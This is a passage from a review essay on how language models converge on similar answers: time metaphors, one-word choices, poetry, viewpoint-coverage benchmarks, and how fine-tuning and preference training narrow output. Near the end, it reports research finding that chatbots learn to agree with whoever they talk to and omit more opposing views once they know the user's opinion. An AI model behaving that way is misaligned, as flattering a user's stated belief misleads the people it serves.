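To test this, they had a language model record what each reply compares time to. Of the 2,150 replies from the original 43 models, 90.2% compared it to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. The newer models used a river in 80.5% of replies. Another instance of the labelling model checked 100 replies from each set without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed about whether a river was present in 98 of the older replies and all 100 of the newer ones. The 43 models aren't the 25 in the plot, but it would be surprising if weaving were common in one group and rare in the other.

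Clustering software gives a less certain answer. At the main settings, three methods found 42, 5 and 4 groups in the original replies. At coarser settings, some of the methods found two groups, so the number of groups depends partly on the settings. The labels are better evidence because anyone can check them against the text.

This correction removes the second cluster but leaves the first intact. If anything, the replies are more uniform when nine in ten use a river than when they are divided between rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration, but they emphasize the many rare comparisons among the 144 in the original replies. However, one model that answered with long lists supplied many of the 144, and without it the number falls to 78. In the newer replies, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in replies that gave more than one metaphor. Models can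 evidently produce these comparisons, but a user who asks for one metaphor will rarely see them.

Time is a convenient example, but it is also the topic on which each model's replies are most similar to one another. A reader who generalizes from it will expect too much repetition on other open-ended questions.

### What the first study couldn't compare

Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their prompts. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that favour rivers might reflect what people write. Identical replies don't by themselves show a hivemind either, since two people who complete "as busy as a ..." will often choose the same word.

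Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts by paying online workers. They didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The test that counted models among the 50 most similar replies lacks a reference value too, because nobody has measured the count for 25 sources known to have different ideas. Fifty replies drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so the count of eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. The test also covers only the most similar 4% of the replies, so a few models could share one stock answer while the rest of the pool varied widely.

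The last dispute is about how to make answers more varied. After one sampling method failed to do this, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this method had never been shown to increase variety, and that rewording prompts does increase it.

### How the paper has changed

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, after the critique appeared, and worded three of the disputed points more cautiously.

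| Point | Text quoted by the critics | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Time metaphors | "form just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Replies to unrelated prompts | The only reference value for similarity | Still there, but "not a matched baseline" |
| Remedies | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | Training is "another crucial component" |

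The first change limits the claim to what the plot shows. The second adds the caveat that the comparison can't separate convergence from the effect of answering the same prompt. The third allows for remedies that don't involve training.

The revision keeps some of the earlier wording. The abstract still describes a "pronounced" hivemind effect, and the limitations section still calls the river and the weaver a "dichotomy", though it adds that this may be an oversimplification. It also says that embeddings may miss some creative variation and that the study doesn't establish why models converge. The revision retains the similarity figures, so anyone citing the paper can rely on the measurements but should use the newer description of them.

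### Are people's answers more varied?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. The researchers selected 390 open-ended prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers. They then collected 50 replies to every prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

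| Source of the two answers | Main embedding model | Second embedding model | Overlap in four-character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.275 |
| Two different models | 0.750 | – | – |
| Two different people | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.133 |

The largest gap, between 0.857 and 0.657, comes from comparing one model with itself and several people with each other. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model. That is a fair point about what people are exposed to, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, because nobody can ask a person the same question fifty times and get a fresh answer each time.

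It is fairer to compare different models with different people. The gap in similarity is smaller here, 0.750 for models against 0.657 for people, but it is consistent, with 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models more alike than people were. The other eight pairs all include one of two very small models whose replies outside English often made no sense. Switching models also brought more variety than asking the same model again.

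With only three human answers per prompt, there are just three pairs to compare, against 1,225 for fifty model replies, so the human figure for any single prompt is unreliable. Averaging over 390 prompts removes most of this noise without biasing the result. But three answers are too few to show how many different ideas people have or how common the most popular one is, so we can't tell from the study whether people would also answer with a river 80% of the time.

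Length is another concern, because the models' replies averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. Davey and colleagues cut every text to its first 500 characters and found that the same-model gap hardly changed, whether they measured it with the second embedding model or by overlapping characters. The cut is crude, since it compares mostly complete human answers with the openings of model replies, which may be the most formulaic part. The researchers didn't apply this check or the other similarity measures to the fairer comparison between different models.

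Some of that gap probably comes from how models write. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found that model replies with different ideas typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, above the 0.657 for replies from two people. The prompts and languages differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that models' replies could score as more alike than people's without sharing more ideas.

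### Why Basque is different

In 12 of the 13 languages, two models gave more similar answers than two people did, while in Basque the people's answers were more similar. Basque also had the smallest difference between same-model replies and human answers on every measure. On the main measure, the difference was 0.076 in Basque and 0.270 in Russian.

Models don't necessarily have more good ideas in Basque. It was among the three languages they translated into worst, and the smallest models sometimes produced incoherent strings of characters, which count as varied when similarity is measured with an embedding model. Across languages and models, better translation from English was associated with a larger gap between how similar a model's answers were and how similar people's answers were. This association remained when Davey and colleagues left out the cases where models often answered in the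 wrong language, so nonsense can't explain all of the association.

The prompts may also have contributed, because people wrote them separately in each language. If the Basque prompts left less room for different answers, people's answers would be more alike. Basque is the only language in the set with few written resources, and ten of the thirteen languages are European, so a single exception isn't enough to identify the cause.

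The study extends the finding beyond English, but it compares answers only within each language. Models could agree on a river in English and on a different answer in Japanese. It also includes no closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### One-word answers

The One-Word Census doesn't depend on embeddings. Parikh put its 96 prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each. Asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. "Apple" came second with 44 answers, and the models gave 122 different words in total.

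In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The Sahara made up 99% of answers for deserts, quartz 98% for minerals and Zeus 96% for mythological gods. Answers varied much more in other categories. Honesty, the most common virtue, made up 23%, and the most common country made up only 31%. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain models' answers. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but only 4 of 828 vegetable answers were "potato", while 92% were "carrot". If models chose among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, their most common answer would make up about 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%.

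Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second choice. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventor answers other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. A user who rejects one model's answer and tries another model may therefore get a new answer, but it will often be the same one that other users get.

The comparison with people uses the older surveys of American undergraduates. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. The exceptions were occupations, where the two groups were almost equal, and countries, where the students' answers were concentrated because most named their own country.

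Pooling eight answers from every model doesn't separate a model repeating itself from different models agreeing. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. Each group's top answer took 75% of the votes among models and 34% among students. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. Models and students had the same favourite in only five categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given.

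These are the clearest figures on agreement between models, but they have limits. The students listed as many items as they could, while the models gave one. The students also came from one country around 2004, and a broader group would probably vary more. The shared categories tend to have an obvious leading example, so the models' average concentration is higher there than across all 96 categories. Wording can also change the answers a great deal. Models asked for "a gemstone" said diamond 30% of the time, but a smaller group of models asked for "a precious stone", the phrase in the student survey, said diamond 88% of the time.

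Some of the 105 models are related, so their answers aren't fully independent. Sixteen belong to the GPT family, and related models share unusual answers more often than expected by chance. But this doesn't explain the broad agreement, since models from American and Chinese companies mostly give the same top answers.

### Which models agree most

Surprisal, which measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of the other models, ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. Almost a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these and found 15 valid, such as pectolite for a mineral. Others were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

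The main American companies' models averaged 1.54 bits, and the main Chinese companies' models averaged 1.59. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50, and small open models 2.33. Small models don't cause the agreement, since the share for "serendipity" rises slightly, to 49%, when they and the character models are left out. Reasoning before answering seems to make models more conventional. Across 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average was 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 with it off.

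Newer models are more conventional in some families but not all. The table gives the scores of an early, a middle and a recent release in each family.

| Family | Early | Middle | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-5, 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | 3.1 Pro, 1.34 | 3.8 Flash, 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.5, 1.17 | 4.7, 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B, 1.98 | 3 235B, 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T, 1.20 |
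| Claude | 3 Haiku, 2.29 | Opus 4.5, 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, 1.61 | V3.2, 3.23 | V4 Pro, 1.81 |

The scores don't decline smoothly, and three examples per family leave out much of the variation. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, scored 1.99. Claude's scores tended to fall until its fifth generation, whose models range from 1.19 to 1.98. When Parikh compared models only with others of similar size, the overall trend across the six families was too weak to distinguish from chance.

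The makeup of the group that defines what is usual explains little of the difference. Newer models dominate that group, which alone could give an older model a high score, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.986) when Parikh used groups with equal numbers of models from three periods.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied poetry, which leaves plenty of room for development and style, unlike one-word answers. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, and gave the prompts to 16 open-weight models, which wrote about 1.13 million poems. Because the prompts varied in wording, a peculiar phrase in one of them couldn't drive the results.

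Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were specific to particular model families. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about imprisonment, two models from different companies both began with cold walls that confine, made of stone in one haiku and steel in the other.

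Matthews and Hamilton also measured the share of distinct content words that two poems of the same form and topic have in common. Haiku overlapped the most, averaging 0.159, and couplets the least, averaging 0.082. Poems by the same model overlapped more than poems by randomly chosen models, so each model has some distinctive patterns of word choice in addition to those it shares with others.

The models can use many more words and rhymes than they usually do. Each model used between about 9,800 and 20,100 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of the rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable. The time metaphors have a similar long tail.

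In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% of pairs accounted for only 12% of the rhymes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' figures because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a larger share of the rhymes. The human poems also differ from the models' poems in form and topic, and published poets are unusually skilled. A fair test would compare the human poems with 1,442 model poems that have the same mix of forms and topics.

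The study also doesn't report how often the human poets used "light", so we can't tell whether 40% is unusual. Poems that share a word can still express different ideas, so the results are good evidence that models reuse stock phrases but weaker evidence that their poems express the same ideas.

### Which claims hold for which questions

The claim that models converge is strongest for questions that ask for an example of something familiar. When answers to these questions are compared by exact matching, there is little doubt that models agree, and they agree more than the students did. If three different models each give a particular answer 80% of the time, all three will give it about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.51), so asking three of them is a poor way to find an alternative.

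For short creative requests, different models clearly tend to give the same answers on at least some topics. We don't know whether models compare time to a river more often than people do. To find out, researchers would need to check how often the river appears in models' metaphors about time and in several hundred by people who definitely wrote them without AI.

For longer answers, the evidence supports the more limited claim that models' texts resemble each other more than people's texts do. Part of that resemblance is in length and style. This matters to a teacher reading thirty similar essays, but it doesn't mean that all thirty make the same argument.

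These studies provide the least evidence about questions of value, such as whether we should fear death. Philosophical, controversial and value-laden questions are a small part of Infinity-Chat, and none of the studies reports separately on whether models take the same side. Embeddings are also poorly suited to measuring this, because a reply defending Epicurus and one defending Nagel would both discuss death, fear, loss and experience, so they could score as very similar despite reaching opposite conclusions. Researchers would have to read or label the positions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with the metaphors.

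## How much of the range of human answers a model covers

A model could compare time to fifty different household objects and still miss most of the comparisons people make. The effective number of comparisons would be 50, but none would be a river, a thief or Borges's tiger. To detect this, researchers need human answers to compare with the model's, and they have to decide what counts as a match.

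### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked a sample of Americans whether the US government should tighten gun laws or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. About 5% accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed gun rights, and the remaining third divided into four other groups.

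Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways a model could reflect such disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable view, usually in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. On guns, the reply would set out all six viewpoints, provided they are all reasonable. A distributionally pluralistic model varies its replies, giving each view as often as it occurs in some population. If a hundred users asked about guns, about 61 would read a case for stricter laws and about five would read the mixed view. A steerable model faithfully represents whatever view the user requests, such as that of a hunter who opposes new restrictions.

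These aims can conflict. If a model lists the same six views every time, its replies will be nearly identical, and the similarity measures used in the hivemind studies will make it look repetitive. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains part of the lost variety in chatbots, whose longer replies combine points that an untuned model would spread over several replies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives varied replies, but each user reads one view and may not realize that there are others.

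### Drawing a boundary around human answers

Yang and colleagues' method measures how much of a set of human answers a model covers, and nobody has to sort the answers first. They randomly split the human answers into halves. One half is the reference set, and the other shows how well a new sample of human answers would cover it. They embed both halves along with an equal number of model replies, then use principal component analysis to drop the directions in which the embeddings vary least.

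They then need a rule for when two answers are close. For each reference answer, they measure the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The median of these distances becomes the radius *ε*, and a ball of that radius around each reference answer forms its neighbourhood. Two scores follow:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{reference answers with a model reply within } \varepsilon}{\text{all reference answers}}$$

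$$\text{in-boundary rate} = \frac{\text{model replies within } \varepsilon \text{ of a reference answer}}{\text{all model replies}}$$

In the rope example, the four human answers are "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model answers "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". Its answers are close to every human answer except "Wear it as a belt", so coverage is 3/4. All of its answers except "Use it as a lash" are close to a human answer, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

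Coverage counts an idea once for every human answer that contains it, so a model can get a respectable score from popular ideas alone. The four human answers contain only three ideas, and the model gave two of them.

### What small models reach

Yang and colleagues tried this on three tasks. People and models listed uses for a rope, listed ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible, or wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. The human stories were 200- to 250-word passages from the website Archive of Our Own. The reference sets held 2,000 rope uses, 500 word lists and 2,000 passages. The table averages five open models, all small by current standards.

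| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Coverage, second human sample | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| In-boundary rate, second human sample | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

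At the higher temperature, the models covered about 56% to 62% as many reference answers as the human sample did. Larger models weren't reliably better. At temperature 1.0, the smaller of the two Qwen models did better than the larger on all three tasks.

Raising the temperature made the models cover more of the human range but put more of their replies outside the boundary, where Yang and colleagues consider them arguably less useful. However, a tenth of the human uses for rope also fell outside, as did the workable lash. If a model's replies fall inside the boundary more often than people's do, it may only be avoiding unusual answers.

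The models did worst on unusual answers. On rope uses, the model with the highest coverage reached 70% as many answers as people did overall, but only 41% as many among the most peripheral three-tenths. For word lists, the best model's figures were 75% overall and 24% for peripheral answers. Generating more replies didn't fix this. When Yang and colleagues increased the human and model samples of rope uses from 200 to 2,000 each, the model's overall figure rose from 52% to 70%, but its figure for peripheral answers fell from 51% to 41% because people's extra answers reached the periphery faster than the model's did.

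Adding more models to the pool helped less and less. For the same total number of replies, a mixture of all five models at both temperatures beat the best single set-up only on word lists, by 0.01. Even with ten times as many replies as there were answers in the human sample, the pool covered only 79% to 89% as much as that sample did.

In fan fiction, the models more easily reached passages that stayed close to the books. Of the passages the best model reached, 89% named a Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series, and they contained more sentence fragments. But the model wrote its 2,000 stories from one bare instruction, while each human writer had their own idea for a story. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect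 of the model's habits. They also couldn't keep each author's work within one half of the data, which may have raised the human score.

The size of the gap depends on the radius. On rope uses, the models' average coverage was 21% of human coverage with a tight radius and 76% with a loose one. The models' average stayed below human coverage on every task, with every radius and all three embedding models that the researchers tried, so the finding that models cover less than people is much more certain than any particular percentage.

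To check the matches, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts. They found that 77% of the rope uses counted as covered were clearly similar to the nearest model reply, as were 23% of those counted as missed. If those rates held for the whole set, the best model's coverage would fall only from 0.62 to about 0.57, because the errors largely cancel. Fan fiction is harder to match. Only 32% of the covered passages clearly shared an event with the nearest model story, so a passage often counts as covered when a model story matches its general theme or manner.

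Variety was an imperfect predictor of coverage. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between variety and coverage was 0.69 for rope uses and 0.35 for fan fiction.

### Counting viewpoints instead of distances

Distances between embeddings work less well for political questions than for uses of a rope, because opposing political arguments can score as similar. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead asked people whether a reply represented their view. The 1,208 participants were Americans chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' replies represented their view. They also voted on at least ten answers by other participants.

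Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions. On the guns question, a reply that satisfied only the groups with 61% and 5% of people would cover two of six viewpoints and score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of people, so the same reply would score 0.66.

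The eight models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Someone who read all eight replies would still miss about 31% of the viewpoints. A hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether a reply represents them. Another possibility is that a balanced reply gets middling ratings from everyone, none of which reach 4.

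These scores depend on the threshold and on small groups of participants. The ranking of models was stable when Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed the threshold, but 0.39 is still not a natural measure of how much is missing. Each question also had only about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings.

The researchers also compared their scores with an existing measure of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. This is plausible because a bland reply can look neutral while leaving out most views. But the comparison includes only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time.

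Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but that figure is an average over tests that each replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and left the other seven models' scores unchanged. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The predicted ratings may help a developer spot large changes, but these results don't support using them to rank models.

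*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, groups similar opinions and summarizes each group. The tested model must list several different opinions in one reply, and an LLM judge checks which of the Reddit groups the list covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief, mainly because models left out more opposing views. Revealing the belief also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions about a personal conflict, from 77.4% to 71.2%.

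The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, and most of its mistakes were lenient ones in which it credited opinions that were related but not the same. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons because the same judge scores every model. That holds only if leniency helps all models equally, and it probably helps vague replies more than precise ones. A model's count of viewpoints is also uncertain, because Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSPECTRA* that leading models systematically overestimate how many distinct views a set of texts contains.

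In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) combine features of these approaches. They extract the aspects that book reviewers discuss, treat combinations of aspects as perspectives, and compare models with human samples of the same size. PluralEval has no such human comparison, so a low score there doesn't show whether another group of commenters would have scored higher.

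### Describing opinion is easier than reproducing it

A distributionally pluralistic model has to give each answer as often as people do. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions on politics, global issues and interest in books. They asked models to answer as a particular group would, such as Republicans or women, and compared the models' answers with real survey results. Their measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If 61% of people say yes and 39% say no, a model that always says yes scores 0.39.

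| Model | States the percentages | Writes out 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best when it stated the percentages. The last column uses the probability of each option as the model's next token, which determines how often users would get that option if they asked repeatedly. Those results are worse than giving every option an equal share, which scores 0.363. Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature setting improved GPT-4's score to 0.273 but barely helped Llama.

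The difference between the first two columns is partly sampling noise, because thirty answers can only approximate the percentages. Even thirty draws from the true distribution would score 0.115 on average. Token probabilities don't have this noise, so the gap between describing opinion and sampling it is real for these models.

A test with a biased coin shows the same weakness and doesn't require knowledge of public opinion. Meister and colleagues told models the probability of heads and asked for a flip. The models' token probabilities were far from the stated probability, although the models could repeat the number or write a plausible series of 30 flips. A later study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), therefore uses stated percentages. Stated percentages are sensible for predicting a survey, but they don't show what the model's users will read.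 All the models in the table are old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Which answers should count?

Every coverage score depends on whose answers form the reference set. OvertonBench uses answers from Americans, Yang and colleagues use fan-fiction writers, and PluralEval uses Reddit users, whom a reviewer of that paper described as heavily male. The multilingual study used volunteers. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether success is defined by the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Whose answers count can matter even for factual questions. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed claims where the answer depends on which authorities one recognizes. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the dispute.

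Researchers also disagree about whether common views should count for more. The same reviewer objected that PluralEval treats a view from a few commenters much like a popular one, although the Overton window depends on public support. Mundada and colleagues replied that language model research now uses "Overton window" to mean the set of reasonable answers, however popular they are. They had also tested separately whether models could rank opinions by popularity.

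An unweighted score depends on how finely someone divides the views. If software split one of the missed viewpoints on guns into three, the score for the reply that covers two would fall from 2/6 to 2/8, while its weighted score would stay at 0.66. But with a weighted score, a developer gets about twelve times as much credit for satisfying the 61% as for satisfying the 5%, and so has less reason to cover rare views. Weighting therefore suits simulating a survey, where the proportions matter, but not helping someone make up their mind about death or gun laws, because they need to see all the arguments, including the rare ones.

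Bad answers are harder to handle. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A popular falsehood about crime rates could qualify under the second condition. Yang and colleagues don't filter their reference sets by merit, so a model loses coverage for missing careless answers as well as ingenious ones. They accept that broader coverage isn't always desirable and leave researchers and the communities concerned to decide when it is. Evaluators could ask raters to remove bad answers first, but on contested questions the raters would disagree about which answers are bad, as they do about which are good.

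Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that the main failure is chatbots learning to agree with whoever is talking to them, rather than missing views. PluralEval's result suggests that the two problems overlap, since the models left out more opposing views once they had the user's opinion. A benchmark with only neutral questions would not detect this effect.

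Developers also have to choose a target. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, organizes it around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI said an earlier update encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one.

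On a question like gun control, a reply that sets out several views fits these principles better than one that argues for a side, unless the user asks for that side. The principles don't require the model to present views in the proportions found in any population. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. But a model that presents only the reasonable views leaves others out, and whoever decides which views are unreasonable is making part of that moral judgment.

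## Why training narrows the replies, and what widens them again

Developers train a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from the web, books and other sources, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn this into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and then train it further to give replies that people prefer or that reward models score highly.

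Post-training makes replies more useful but often less varied. They concentrate on one or a few answers when many would be good, a problem known as mode collapse. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained versions of the same Qwen and Llama models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". An LLM judge labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. Many of the base models' stories were poor or off topic, however, so base models aren't a simple alternative.

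### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make each example reply more probable. Suppose the examples include a hundred replies to the prompt about time, of which 80 compare time to a river and 20 to a thief. The model fits them best when it gives the river a probability of 0.8 and the thief 0.2. If the only example uses a river, the best fit gives the river a probability of 1, even if the developer thought a thief would be just as good, because the data doesn't include that judgment.

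Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The fewer topics a set had, the less varied the model's stories were. In other experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted their fine-tuning data more closely or had seen more examples. Larger models fit the data more closely, which could explain why they lose more variety.

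Replies are most likely to narrow when a few writers, or another model, supply all the training examples. Having only one answer per prompt isn't enough to cause this. A model could still learn many comparisons from a thousand similar prompts with one metaphor each, if a thousand people had written the metaphors independently.

### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

The later stages of post-training depend on ratings, and raters seem to like familiar replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to favour replies a base model would be more likely to write, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A rater choosing between a river and a dumbwaiter may pick the river partly because it reads smoothly.

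Reinforcement learning can turn such a preference into a rule. The model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the fine-tuned model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength *β*. For a reply *y* with reward *r*(*y*), the distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty is

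$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

With two possible answers, A and B, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and 52% of raters prefer A. In reward models, the difference in reward between A and B is usually the log of the odds that a rater prefers A, which here is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. The table shows how often the trained model would give A.

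| Penalty strength *β* | Share of replies that give A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% |

When the strength *β* is 1, the model gives answers in the same proportions as the raters' votes. Developers usually set *β* well below 1, so an almost even split among raters can produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A low *β* also amplifies the reward model's errors, and a reward gap of 0.08 could easily be an error.

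Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If the reference model gives the river 80% of the time and the thief 20%, and both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reward that favors familiar replies makes the odds more uneven. If the reward includes *α* times the log of the reply's probability under the reference model, the formula raises that probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. When *α* equals *β*, the power is 2, and the river's share rises from 80% to 94%, the same as at a temperature of 0.5.

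The formula describes the result of training to completion, and developers often stop earlier. But it shows that the narrowing is part of the objective, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it. According to Skobelev and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found more broadly that common combinations of reward and penalty have a single-peaked or concentrated optimum, whichever direction of the KL divergence the developer uses. The same optimum applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

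### Which stage does the damage?

Some developers of open models publish copies saved between the stages of post-training. Parikh tested the one-word prompts on such copies from three training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' answers most towards those of other models, and later stages changed little. Fortier and colleagues, whom Parikh cites, also found that the answers had already converged after fine-tuning, and argue that fine-tuning amplifies a tendency the base model already had.

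Other studies place the loss later in training. A study by Liu, also cited in the census, attributes a model's tendency to repeat itself to preference training. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, but found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following. *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) may explain the disagreement. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that some model families lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

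The studies also measure different things. Parikh measures whether a model moves towards other models' answers, which can happen without any loss of variety. For example, a model that switches from always saying "elm" to always saying "oak", as other models do, is no more repetitive than before. One-word answers may also exaggerate the role of fine-tuning, because post-training concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, and a one-word answer consists only of that start.

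Fine-tuning alone can greatly reduce variety. Springer and colleagues trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters without any preference training, and the average entropy of its story features fell from 8.56 to 6.88. That cuts the effective number of alternatives by at least two-thirds, whether entropy is measured in bits or nats. Since either fine-tuning or preference training can cause the loss, a developer who protects variety in only one stage may still lose it in the other.

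### Temperature and cut-offs

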